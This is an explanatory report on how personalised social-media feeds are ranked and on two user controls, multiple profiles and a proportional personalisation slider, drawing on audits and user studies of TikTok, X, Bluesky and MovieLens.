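# Multiple profiles and adjustable personalisation: two ways for users to control algorithmic feeds

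## How a personalised feed works and what an on/off switch leaves out

A feed is the scrolling list of posts, videos or articles that people see when they open an app such as TikTok, X or LinkedIn. In a personalised feed, software called a recommender system picks and orders the items separately for each user, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different lists. The system bases its choices on a user profile, which stores what the person has watched, liked, skipped and searched for, and the interests the system infers from this behaviour.

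Most platforms keep one such profile per person. A user who dislikes the resulting feed can react to single posts or, sometimes, turn personalisation off altogether. Two finer controls lie between those options. Multiple profiles let a person switch between several differently personalised feeds. A proportional opt-out lets them decide how much of the feed should come from their profile. The effect of either control depends on how the feed is produced.

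### From candidates to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed, which makes it an easy case to follow. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced posts through the 2025 version. When a user opens the For You timeline, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers, and the system finds them through models of the user's interests, one of which sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. Filters drop posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A ranking model then predicts, for every remaining post, the probability of each of 15 reactions by this particular user, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions:

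score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The system next makes a few adjustments. For example, under the code's default settings, a reply from someone the user does not follow has its score multiplied by 0.5625. The system then sorts the posts and inserts advertisements.

The system uses the user profile twice, first to find candidates and then to make predictions, but the platform sets the weights. Newer code that X released in January 2026 still adds up weighted predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights X published that August cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Such a change can reorder a feed even when the user profile stays the same.

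LinkedIn's feed follows much the same sequence, as the company's engineers Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. A member's profile contains up to 1,000 recent posts that the member saw, each paired with the member's response, although LinkedIn discards most of the posts that drew no click. The company updates its ranking models daily with the newest reactions. The engineers also had to include a measure of each post's general popularity, which a member's own history does not contain, so even a heavily personalised score depends partly on information that is not about the member.

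*Recommended Selves* (2026) summarises the scoring step as checking how similar users reacted to similar posts. What someone sees therefore depends a good deal on which other users their profile groups them with.

### How a few clicks change the next feed

Suppose a feed has ten slots and five topics. The user profile is five numbers, one per topic, each starting at 2, and the system divides the slots among the topics in proportion to these numbers. Whenever the user opens an item, the system adds 5 to that topic's number. Real systems are far more sophisticated, but they also use the profile to choose what the user sees and update it based on what the user opens.

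The first feed has two items on each topic. The user opens both cooking videos, which raises cooking to 12 points while the other topics stay at 2. Cooking now has 12 of the 20 points, so it gets six of the next ten slots. The user opens four of those six. Cooking rises to 32 of 40 points and gets eight slots, which leaves two for the other four topics.

| | Cooking | Football | Music | Travel | Politics |
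|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After two clicks on cooking | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After four more | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Travel disappeared from the feed even though the user never objected to it. This happened because the second feed gave the user six chances to click on cooking and one to click on travel, and clicks are the only information this system uses.

TikTok's feed shifts about as readily. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, set up test accounts that searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. The accounts then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was cooking, 89 of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped every video. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3.

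In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used bots in the summer of 2024 to find when the feed starts showing markedly more videos that match a user's interest. This happened after about 66 videos on average for gaming and about 140 for food. The more matching videos a bot received, the fewer new hashtags it saw (correlations between −0.71 and −0.92), although some of that is bound to happen when videos on one topic repeat the same hashtags. The bots liked and rewatched every matching video and followed its creator, which is more than most people do, so a real user's feed may well change more slowly. Platforms also change their systems often, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found such audits hard to reproduce and soon outdated. The direction of the effect is therefore probably more reliable than the exact counts.

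### What the switch can express

A full opt-out replaces the personalised feed with one that does not use the user profile. The system then needs some other way to choose. It can take items at random, take whatever is most popular, or leave the choice to an editor; it can also show a chronological feed, which consists of posts from followed accounts, newest first. (EU law obliges the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling.)

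Switching from a personalised feed to a chronological one can greatly change what a user sees. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed on 1,120 artificial accounts in 2024. The For You feed contained 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarising content. These differences cannot all be attributed to personalisation. The For You feed amplified right-leaning posts for users of every political leaning, which suggests that the ranking system in general caused that amplification, rather than individual profiles. A chronological feed removes both the profile and the ranking by predicted engagement, so comparing the two feeds cannot separate their effects.

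People who turn personalisation off may later turn it back on. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Three had turned personalisation off on Xiaohongshu, for privacy or to avoid getting hooked, but all three turned it back on because the feed had become much less relevant and engaging. This is a small number of people, but they had an understandable problem. They objected to one aspect of personalisation, and their only option was to turn all of it off.

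A single profile pools a user's interests, even if they want different things at different times, such as work news in the morning and games at night. Baumann and colleagues gave some of their bots two interests, gaming and food, and had them respond to both in the same way. In the long run the feed settled at about 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% neither. The bots had not expressed a preference for that mix, and no setting would have let them choose only food at dinner time. Users who understand the pooling sometimes avoid posts they would otherwise engage with, for fear of how doing so will change their feed, according to research cited in *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025).

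Other people want a feed that is mostly familiar, with some variety. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, and one idea that came up was a balance of "3/4 familiar, 1/4 different". An on/off switch can't set such a balance. Platforms already mix personalised content with other content, but users can't choose the proportion. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* cites an earlier audit in which only around 30–50% of videos were personalised.

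### Two finer controls

Multiple profiles are for people who want different things from a feed at different times. One person keeps several user profiles, or several saved sets of feed settings, and chooses which is active. Wu and colleagues sketched a version called Personal Modes, in which a user saves a configuration under a name or picks a ready-made one such as "Focus" or "Relaxing", then switches between them with a button on the feed page. Pilot, which Goyal and colleagues built on the social network Bluesky, lets a user create several independent feeds, each with its own sources, filters and sorting rules. Any such design risks contamination, where behaviour under one profile changes what another recommends. If watching gaming videos in the evening still changes the work feed the next morning, switching profiles gives the user little extra control.

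A proportional opt-out serves users who want a feed that is mostly, but not entirely, familiar. The user sets the personalised share, s, the fraction of items that the system selects using their profile. At s = 1 the feed is fully personalised, and at s = 0 the user has fully opted out. At s = 0.75, the system chooses 15 of every 20 items with the profile and five without it. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) argued for this sort of control on the ground that existing tools let people refine the algorithm's recommendations without first letting them say whether they want any. Wu and colleagues designed it as a slider, Adventure Balance, with an option to schedule the unfamiliar material for chosen hours. Their slider and modes were parts of a clickable mock-up with no working recommender behind it, so the interviews can show what people thought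 of the idea but not how it would change a feed. The two controls can also be combined by giving a saved mode its own slider setting.

### Agency and diversity

Advocates of these controls promise more user agency and more varied feeds, and both terms hide a distinction that matters for the evidence.

Kaplan and colleagues define agency as a user's ability to influence the content they see. Perceived control is how much of that ability users say they have. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale, as Wu and colleagues did when they asked people how strongly they agreed that a system lets them influence its recommendations. Effective control is how much a user's setting or action changes what the feed shows, so measuring it requires looking at the feed. Kaplan and colleagues did this by copying one cooking-heavy TikTok account several times and having the copies behave differently.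 Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested".

That button works rather well, at least while the user keeps pressing it. But TikTok hides it in the share menu or behind a long press, and several people interviewed by Li and colleagues thought the equivalent buttons on their own platforms were weak or slow. Users can think a control is ineffective when it works, and they can also misjudge its results. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a study that let users control the diversity of their feed and found no correlation between the diversity they got and the diversity they perceived.

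Diversity needs a similar split. Exposure diversity is how varied the items are that the system shows, and consumption diversity is how varied the items are that the user opens, watches or reads. A common measure for either is the Gini-Simpson index. Take the share of items on each topic, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from one:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The result is the probability that two items drawn at random from the feed (putting the first back before drawing the second) belong to different topics. The last feed in the cooking example has topic shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so D = 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. The first feed, with five topics at 0.2 each, gives D = 1 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.80, and the one in between gives 0.60. With k topics the index cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, so 0.80 is the maximum for five. Some research papers report the sum of squares itself,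 so a higher value doesn't always mean more diversity. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022), for example, presents a Simpson index on which a smaller value means more diversity.

The index depends entirely on how someone has sorted the items into topics, so ten political articles from one party's point of view score the same as ten from across the spectrum.

What a feed shows people can differ from what they read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analysed six months of logs from a mobile news app and found that people's clicks were less varied than the app's recommendations. Part of that gap reflected only the number of articles, since someone who opens five articles cannot cover as many topics as a list of a hundred. After Park reduced the recommendations to the same number as the clicks, a gap remained among users with enough data: the sum of squared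 shares was 0.082 higher for clicks, so D was 0.082 lower. Only 11.29% of clicks went to articles on that day's recommendation list, compared with the 9.13% expected by chance. Readers also arrived through headlines, category tabs, search and notifications. A control that makes recommendations more varied may therefore have much less effect on the variety of what people read.

### How people steer their feeds now

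Users already try to shape their feeds. Li and colleagues sorted what their interviewees did into three kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is direct input, such as pressing "Not interested" or blocking an account. Unintentional implicit feedback is ordinary use that the system draws conclusions from. Intentional implicit feedback, which falls between the two, is ordinary-looking behaviour that a user performs on purpose, expecting the system to take it as a signal. People swiped past videos faster than they needed to, or lingered on a post to get more like it. One spoke loudly about chosen topics, hoping the phone was listening.

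Eighteen of the 34 participants wanted more variety. Li and colleagues counted 29 instances of participants trying to get it, counting each pairing of a behaviour and a purpose once per participant. People changed their behaviour in 24 of these instances, most often by searching for a new topic, and used an explicit control in only five.

This does not show that people prefer to influence their feeds indirectly. The same group used explicit controls in 10 of 12 instances to get rid of offensive or low-quality material, which the platforms have buttons for. There was no button to ask for a more varied feed. Most of the explicit controls that people mentioned were for seeing less of something, and most acted on one post or account at a time. The interviews date from 2022 and 2023 and most participants were between 18 and 25, so the proportions may not carry over to other users, but the lack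 of a button for variety does not depend on the sample.

Searching is also a clumsy substitute, because every search is added to the user's one profile. Some participants looked something up once and then found their feed full of it. Another had searched many times for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*. After they lost interest and searched for a different series, the *Haikyuu!!* posts kept coming.

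## Keeping several profiles: what each one stores and how they are kept apart

When one profile holds several interests, a system can end up recommending things that suit none of them. A small calculation shows how. Many recommender systems describe users and items with lists of numbers called embeddings. To score an item, the system multiplies the user's list and the item's list entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose two numbers are enough, the first for cooking and the second for politics. A recipe video is then (1, 0) and an election report is (0, 1). A video of a politician touring a food market touches on both topics, so it is (0.71, 0.71). (The figure is 0.71 rather than 1 so that all three lists have the same geometric length and no video scores higher just because its numbers are bigger.)

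A user who watches recipes and election reports equally often has two interests, which can be written as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A system that stores only one vector per user averages them to (0.5, 0.5).

| Video | Score under the averaged profile (0.5, 0.5) | Score under a separate cooking profile (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Food market tour | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Election report | 0.50 | 0.00 |

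The averaged profile puts the food market tour first, although this user has never watched anything like it. Under a separate cooking profile, the recipe comes first.

This can happen even when the two interests are unequal. If cooking makes up a share w of what the user watches, the profile is (w, 1 − w). The recipe scores w and the election report scores 1 − w. The tour scores 0.71 whatever w is, so it comes first whenever w is between 0.29 and 0.71. Above that range, recipes come first and election reports come last, even on election night. Real systems use much longer lists and many other signals, so their errors are more complicated than this one.

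### Clicks that people hold back

Many users know that what they click today affects their feed tomorrow, and some hold back because of it. One person interviewed for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) had no cat and avoided searching for cat food for a friend, because the search would signal an interest. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), one participant sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked so that the feed would not fill with similar ones. Another worried when a friend with different taste in music wanted to search for something on their phone.

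Cen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end of the session and half did not. Those who expected them pressed "like" and "dislike" more often, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. So people do act with future recommendations in mind, although in this experiment they mostly gave the system more information rather than less.

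Estimates of how many people hold back depend on how researchers ask. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 US users, and 62 said they had avoided interacting with something in order to see less of it. That figure includes people who skipped things they disliked anyway and so gave nothing up. *OtherTube* (Bhuiyan, Bautista Isaza and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring how many people hold back from things they want to watch. Its browser extension showed 41 participants strangers' YouTube recommendations for ten days, and four hesitated to watch a video for fear of changing what YouTube would recommend later. In the music study, about 47% of participants described deliberately shaping their recommendations on the platforms they used. However, ChatGPT classified those answers, and its results varied considerably across ten runs (the standard deviation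 was 19 percentage points).

There is some evidence for this worry. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that watching a topic leaves a "stain" on a user's recommendations, which no method reliably removes if the user keeps watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues saw something similar on TikTok when many of their test accounts stopped rejecting a topic and started watching it again. Their feeds could "relapse" until the topic dominated. A user with a single profile can stop watching a topic they no longer want, but has no such remedy for a topic they want only on Saturdays.

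### Three ways to store several profiles

Designers can separate a person's interests at three levels: the account, the history, or the settings that the system applies to the history.

| Design | What the platform stores | What a switch changes | Where contamination can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | A complete account for each profile | History, follows, subscriptions and settings | The platform links the accounts, for instance through a shared phone |
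| Separate histories in one account | One account with several histories | Which history the system reads and adds to | The profiles share details such as location or follows |
| One history with several saved settings | One history and several sets of settings | How the system uses the history | Every click, in any mode, changes the shared history |

People can keep separate accounts without the platform's help, which is probably why they already do. One participant in the music study kept many YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect the main one, and others kept different accounts for different moods. Private browsing is a more limited version, since it gives the user a temporary profile that does not carry over to the next session.

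TikTok's behaviour suggests that this can work. Kaplan and colleagues found that the app treated their copied accounts indistinguishably until the accounts behaved differently, so the feed depended heavily on what each account had done. A platform may still connect two accounts that one person uses on one phone, and the user has to rebuild follows and subscriptions in each. (A second account with a different provider also raises the question of whether any data can move with the user.)

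When one account holds separate histories, the platform records each click under whichever profile is active. Streaming services such as Netflix have long done this for households. In the cooking example, the cooking profile stays at (1, 0) however much politics the user watches under the other profile. Profiles can still affect each other through any data they share. If they all draw on the same list of followed accounts, following a senator in the politics profile may put the senator's posts in the cooking feed. Users can also mix the histories by forgetting to switch profiles.

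Sharing some data between profiles is useful. A person who moves to another city, for example, probably wants the local news to change in every profile. So a designer has to decide which data to keep separate, and it may make sense to separate watch history but not location or language.

Contamination is hardest to avoid when several saved settings share one history. Suppose the user saves a cooking mode that leaves the cooking number unchanged and multiplies the politics number by 0.2. While the shared history is balanced, the mode turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.1). The recipe scores 0.50, the food market tour 0.43 and the election report 0.10, so the mode works as intended.

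Then an election comes, and a month in politics mode shifts the user's shared history to (0.1, 0.9). The same cooking mode now produces (0.1, 0.18), which ranks the tour first with 0.20, the election report second with 0.18 and the recipe last with 0.10. The user has not changed the cooking mode's settings, but it no longer favours cooking. Multiplying politics by zero would put the recipe back on top, but the mode would then be a filter, and the user would have to list in advance every unwanted topic that might appear.

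Pilot, the Bluesky system from Goyal and colleagues, avoids this by not inferring a profile from ordinary behaviour such as reading or skipping posts. Instead, a user can give posts that mention a certain keyword a weight of +2 in one feed, which moves them up in that feed and leaves the others unchanged. However, if two feeds draw on the user's Following timeline, both will change when the user follows someone new.

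### Interests that the platform separates by itself

In all three designs, the user says which interest is active. Many platforms also separate a person's interests without asking them. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Chen and Sun, 2025) reviews systems that extract several interests from one person's history, and *MIMA* (2026) calls this a key technique in industrial recommender systems.

*PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) describes how Pinterest sorts each user's actions into clusters with Ward's method, which starts with every action in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. The system represents each cluster by one actual pin (an image that users save) rather than by an average. In the cooking example, that pin would be a recipe or an election report, never a point halfway between them. Pinterest put the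 system into production, and it significantly outperformed methods that use a single embedding, in offline tests and in experiments with live users.

Other systems learn several embeddings per user directly. According to *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026), they commonly score an item by whichever of the user's embeddings fits it best:

score = max(u₁ · v, u₂ · v, …, u_M · v)

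Here v is the item's embedding, u₁ to u_M are the user's embeddings, and the dot is the multiply-and-add step described earlier. If the user's embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the recipe and the election report each score 1 and the food market tour scores 0.71. This avoids the averaging problem without requiring the user to do anything.

This is a good argument against using multiple profiles only to fix averaging. But the recipe and the election report now get the same score, even though the user came to find something for dinner, because the formula doesn't account for what the user wants at the moment. *MIMA* notes that existing methods usually do not model how likely each interest is to be active for the current user. A better model could estimate this from the time of day or the last few clicks, while a user with several profiles can indicate the current interest directly by switching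 profiles.

Inferred interests can also be wrong. *MIMA* describes "interest collapse", in which the embeddings that should capture different interests become nearly identical. If both embeddings in the example drifted to (0.71, 0.71), the food market tour would come first again. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* says that current methods aren't mathematically guaranteed to find a user's different needs, and that it is unclear whether the embeddings accurately capture different preferences. A user who never sees these inferred interests can't rename, delete or correct them.

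### Recommender personae

One proposal is that the provider should prepare a few profiles, each presented as a character, for users to choose from.

It comes from Harambam, Helberger and van Hoboken (2018), in *Democratizing algorithmic news recommenders*, who wanted to give news readers a "voice" in what an algorithm selects for them. They distinguish four ways of having one:

- **Alternation** is switching between recommenders.
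- **Awareness** is learning what data a recommender uses and how it selects.
- **Adjustment** is changing its settings or the data it relies on.
- **Obfuscation** is hiding or scrambling one's data so that the recommender cannot build an accurate profile.

Research on feeds includes examples of all four. People who keep several YouTube accounts are practising alternation. Pilot supports awareness by showing how each post got its score, and adjustment by letting users change the weights. One participant in the music study used obfuscation on YouTube. To stay unpredictable, they liked videos they didn't enjoy, disliked ones they did, and sometimes left the room with a video playing.

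Harambam and colleagues argue for recommender personae, which are ready-made configurations of the algorithm that a reader can choose between. The reader mainly switches between these configurations, with much of the adjustment done in advance. Harambam told de Valk, in *Recommendation avatars give news algorithms a face*, that existing controls tend to be a complicated set of checkboxes and sliders, like cookie settings. He compared a persona to a friend who shows you around and whose taste you know.

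For Van den Bogaert, Geerts and Harambam (2024), in *Putting a Human Face on the Algorithm*, the researchers asked 27 Dutch and Belgian news readers what such personae should be. De Valk describes how the study went. Fifteen people first spent a week answering questions after reading a news article each day, such as why they had read it and what mood they were in before and after. They then took part in an online workshop that produced eight personae:

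| Persona | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Paper Boy | The latest news |
| Expert | Detailed background articles |
| Explorer | Articles outside the reader's usual interests |
| Devil's Advocate | Opinion pieces that oppose the reader's views |
| Diplomat | Articles from other ideological perspectives |
| Tipster | Useful information and advice |
| Idler | Entertainment |
| Uplifter | Positive news |

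The researchers had not expected the Devil's Advocate, which came from participants who sometimes wanted to read things that challenged or even annoyed them. Another 12 people then discussed the eight personae in interviews. They liked the general idea but thought there were too many personae and that some were too similar. The researchers cut the set to three: the Expert; the Challenger, which covers unfamiliar topics and opposing views; and the Unwinder, which offers light news.

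These three match the main reasons participants gave for reading news, but 27 people are too few to show that most readers would want the same set. The study also did not test whether an algorithm could perform these roles convincingly. Selecting articles that a given reader will find uplifting is much harder than saying that an Uplifter recommends positive news.

A persona is also only a description of what the reader wants, so a provider could build it on any of the three storage designs. An Expert could favour long background articles without any data about the reader. Strict separation would suit an Unwinder much better than a Challenger, which needs a record of what the reader usually reads and thinks in order to depart from it. A separate, empty history would not give the Challenger that record. If it shared the main history, each challenging article the reader opened would make that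 topic look more like one of their usual interests, and the Challenger would have to recommend less familiar topics.

### Personal Modes

Users can also build their own profiles with Personal Modes, a feature Wu and colleagues sketched on a mock-up of TikTok. Each mode combines settings from two other parts of the mock-up.

In the first part, users set how strongly the system relies on each of five kinds of data: demographics, search history, interactions such as clicks and viewing time, interests they have stated, and the activity of friends and similar users. They can also choose between recent and long-term behaviour. The second part covers unfamiliar content and includes the Adventure Balance slider and a separate control called Disruption. Disruption uses the profile to find posts that go against the user's usual interests or beliefs. It can be off, or it can supply one post in fifty,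 one in ten or every post.

To create a mode, the user arranges these settings, saves them under a name and, if they like, adds a tone (positive, neutral or challenging, for example) and a focus such as work, learning or entertainment. Users who don't want to start from nothing can pick one of four presets:

- **Motivational** offers energising content to build confidence before a task.
- **Focus** keeps to the task and cuts distractions.
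- **Relaxing** offers comforting posts on familiar interests, with a little exploration.
- **Fresh** offers varied and thought-provoking material.

In a third route, the system detects a recurring pattern in how someone browses and sends a message suggesting that they save it as a mode. Users could then see, name or refuse the kind of interest that platforms already infer. Pinterest's clusters, each represented by a real pin, look well suited to such a prompt.

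The button for changing modes, the Mode Switcher, also lets the user return to the default feed.

Because a mode consists of settings, the design does not specify what happens to data about the user's behaviour in that mode. If all modes share one history, watching comedy clips in Relaxing mode one evening can change the Focus feed the next morning. Two interviewees raised this problem, and one suggested letting users decide whether to keep or discard the data from each mode. The choice between recent and long-term behaviour partly protects against this. A Focus mode that relies on long-term behaviour would barely change after one evening of comedy, although it would also be slow to reflect a new project at work.

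### Less data for each profile, and more upkeep

Splitting a history leaves each profile with less to learn from. If a person has made 200 choices and divides them evenly among four profiles, each profile has 50. Suppose the system wants to estimate how often the person picks a long video over a short one, and the true figure is 50%. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically strays, is

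√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for the pooled estimate (n = 200) and twice as large, about 7.1 points, for each profile's estimate (n = 50).

The pooled estimate may be precise, however, and still describe neither profile. If the person picks long videos 90% of the time in one profile and 10% in another, the average is 50%. Splitting therefore helps when a person wants very different things at different times and uses each profile often, but it does harm when the profiles are much alike or one of them is used only once a month.

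On some platforms, 50 interactions may be too few to personalise a feed. Baumann and colleagues' TikTok bots saw more than 50 videos, on average, before the feed clearly shifted towards their interests. A new profile could instead begin as a copy of an old one. Kaplan and colleagues showed, by copying accounts, that a full history can be duplicated and will produce an equivalent feed. The copy would also include the unwanted interests, so a user who wants to escape them would do better with an empty profile.

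Profiles also need maintenance. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work of cleaning up stored rules that no longer match what the user wants, especially once several rules interact. Quick reactions to single posts often create this debt, because a rule takes a second to make and then stays in force. The work grows with each profile. A Personal Mode contains about a dozen settings, so a user with four modes has about fifty to keep current, which helps explain the appeal of presets. With learned histories, the user doesn't have to write rules but must remember to switch profiles before clicking.

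### What the platform learns

Several profiles can reveal more or less about a person than a single profile, depending on whether the platform can connect them. With modes inside one account, the platform keeps the full history and also learns, in the user's own words, when the user is working, relaxing or looking for encouragement. Accounts that the platform cannot link reveal less, because each shows only part of the person's life.

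Biega, Saha Roy and Weikum (2017), in *Privacy through Solidarity*, took the second possibility much further with a scheme called Mediator Accounts. An independent proxy sits between users and a service such as a search engine. It splits each person's history into pieces and combines pieces from different people into artificial accounts, which are the only accounts visible to the service. When someone makes a request, the proxy sends it from one of these accounts, returns the result and deletes the record of who asked.

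The proxy chooses an account for each request. Sending similar requests through the same account keeps the results relevant, while spreading them at random hides the person better. The balance depends on α, the probability that the proxy picks an account at random instead of the one whose contents best fit the request.

Biega and colleagues tested this on two sets of existing data. The first contained 253,000 search queries from 975 users, which they constructed from questions on the Stack Exchange forums. The second contained about 197,000 Amazon music ratings by 1,719 users. For each set, they created as many mediator accounts as there were users.

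| How the proxy assigned requests | Search: change in ranking | Search: privacy gain | Music: change in predicted ratings | Music: privacy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts, no mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By topic (α = 0) | 0.170 | 0.320 | 0.501 | 0.073 |
| At random (α = 1) | 0.266 | 0.863 | 0.690 | 0.262 |

The change in ranking is one minus Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when two lists have the same order. The privacy gain measures how much a user's mix of topics differs from that of the most similar mediator account, so a higher figure means the user is harder to recognise. The change in predicted ratings is the average squared difference between ratings, which are on a scale of one to five.

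Splitting by topic changed the results less than splitting at random in both tests, even though the accounts also contained strangers' data. This supports dividing profiles by interest, but the results still changed noticeably. A mean squared difference of 0.501 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. These figures measure only how far the results moved from those of the original profile, not whether users would have found them worse. If averaging had made the original profile's results worse, some of the changes might have been improvements.

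The music test also differs from multiple profiles in that the proxy predicted a person's rating by combining the predictions from all the accounts that held pieces of that person's history, weighting each by the size of the piece. A user who switches to a cooking profile wants recommendations based only on that profile's history.

People with varied interests benefited most. Their histories broke into pieces that each made sense on its own, so the proxy could scatter the pieces widely and still keep the results relevant. A single averaged profile also works worst for these people. Someone who searches for only one subject gains little, because every piece of their history reveals that subject.

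The scheme requires users to trust the proxy instead of the service, because the proxy sees each request and they rely on it to delete the links. The service would also have to allow the proxy. A person who opens four accounts on one phone doesn't need a proxy or anyone's permission, but the platform may still be able to tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

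## Switching between feeds: who does it and what follows

Separate profiles help only people who switch between them. Evidence on who switches comes from MovieLens, a film site that let users switch between recommendation algorithms in 2014, and from Bluesky, where people can choose among tens of thousands of feeds that other users built. Researchers have also simulated what happens to a person's profile when each feed has a different provider.

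### What changes at a switch

Switching feeds can change the ranking rule, the data it uses, or both. The change may last for one visit or until the user switches again, and the system has to record the user's next clicks somewhere.

*Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) describes a switch on MovieLens that changed only the ranking rule. The user picked an algorithm from a menu in the top bar, and the page immediately reloaded with that algorithm's list. The choice applied to the whole site, including search results and the predicted rating for each film, until the user picked another. All ratings went into one database, so rating a film while using one algorithm could change what another recommended.

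On Bluesky, switching feeds changes who ranks the posts. Users pin feeds to a bar and swipe between them. Each time a user opens a feed that someone else built, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server run by the feed's maker, as Greenwood and Garg (2026) explain in *Paper Skygest*. The server returns an ordered list of posts, and Bluesky displays them, except those deleted by their authors or excluded by Bluesky's moderation. The pins stay in place between visits, and going back to another feed takes one swipe.

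Likes on Bluesky are public, so any feed maker can read them, but the public record doesn't show which feed the person was using. Since October 2025, Bluesky has also sent each feed's maker private records of what people do while using that feed. Makers can choose whether to receive these records, according to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, a guide for developers who use the open protocol behind Bluesky.

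Because likes are public, contamination can occur even between feeds with unconnected makers. Spacecowboy, the pseudonymous maker of the popular For You feed, explains in *Serving the For You feed* that it finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. If someone likes ten posts about roses in a gardening feed, For You can match them with rose growers and start recommending what those growers like, even though they liked nothing while using For You. The gardening feed won't change if it shows everyone the posts that contain certain keywords. A Bluesky user who wants to keep two interests apart therefore needs feeds that ignore likes, or a second account.

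### The MovieLens experiment

MovieLens offered four algorithms. It named them after characters from role-playing games, so that users could remember them without knowing exactly how they worked.

| Name | What it based its predictions on | What users were told |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | Average ratings | "non-personalized" |
| Bard | Points the user had given to groups of films | Based on those points |
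| Warrior | The user's ratings of similar films | "based on ratings" |
| Wizard | Patterns across all users' ratings | "based on ratings" |

The Warrior treated two films as similar if the same people tended to rate both above or below average. The Wizard learned 50 numbers for each user and each film, much like the embeddings described earlier. A film's recent popularity made up 10% of its ranking score, whichever algorithm the user chose.

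The study covered 3,005 existing users who visited a redesigned version of the site between November 2014 and March 2015. Half had held their accounts for more than four and a half years. The site assigned each person at random to the Peasant, Warrior or Wizard and showed a short notice pointing out the menu.

In total, 748 people (24.9%) changed algorithm at least once, and 539 of them ended up with a different algorithm from the one they started with. People who started with the Peasant were the most likely to switch. The median number of changes was three, which is enough to try the alternatives and go back to a favourite. The median switcher made their first change within ten minutes and their last within 18 hours, and 63% did all their switching in a single session. One person made 7,296 of the 11,423 logged changes.

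The Wizard was the most common final choice, followed fairly closely by the Warrior. Far fewer people settled on the Peasant. The menu described the Peasant as non-personalised, so some people may have rejected it because of that description rather than its recommendations.

Ekstrand and colleagues tried to predict which users would switch and which algorithm they would choose. A user's account age, number of ratings and variety of rated films predicted neither. The algorithms did give people a real choice, since three lists of 24 films, one from each of the randomly assigned algorithms, contained an average of 53.8 different titles per user. If a provider can't tell in advance who will prefer which algorithm, it has a good reason to let people choose. But these are only three traits, and a large platform today could base its predictions on far more information.

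Switchers were also more likely to come back. Among people who joined early enough to be followed for a month, 83.4% of switchers signed in again at least a week later, compared with 54.5% of the others. Switching may not be the reason, because people who use a site a lot are probably more likely both to return and to try its menus.

Users seem to have looked for the best algorithm and then stuck with it. Only 21.4% of switchers changed more than five times, whereas someone with one profile for work and another for weekends would keep switching. But MovieLens gave users little reason to keep switching, since its two most popular options had the same description and none was meant for a particular mood or purpose. Choosing a film for the evening is also quite different from scrolling through a feed several times a day.

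The 25% figure is also hard to apply to social media because it comes from long-standing members of a non-commercial film site who had just seen a notice about the new menu. A similar control deep in an app's settings would probably attract fewer people. On the other hand, the logs do not record who opened the menu, read the options and decided to keep what they had, so the study counts these people as non-users even though, in a sense, they used the control too.

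### Bluesky's feeds and the people who make them

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who make these feeds and two developers of feed-building tools. They also collected data on 88,302 feeds in January 2026.

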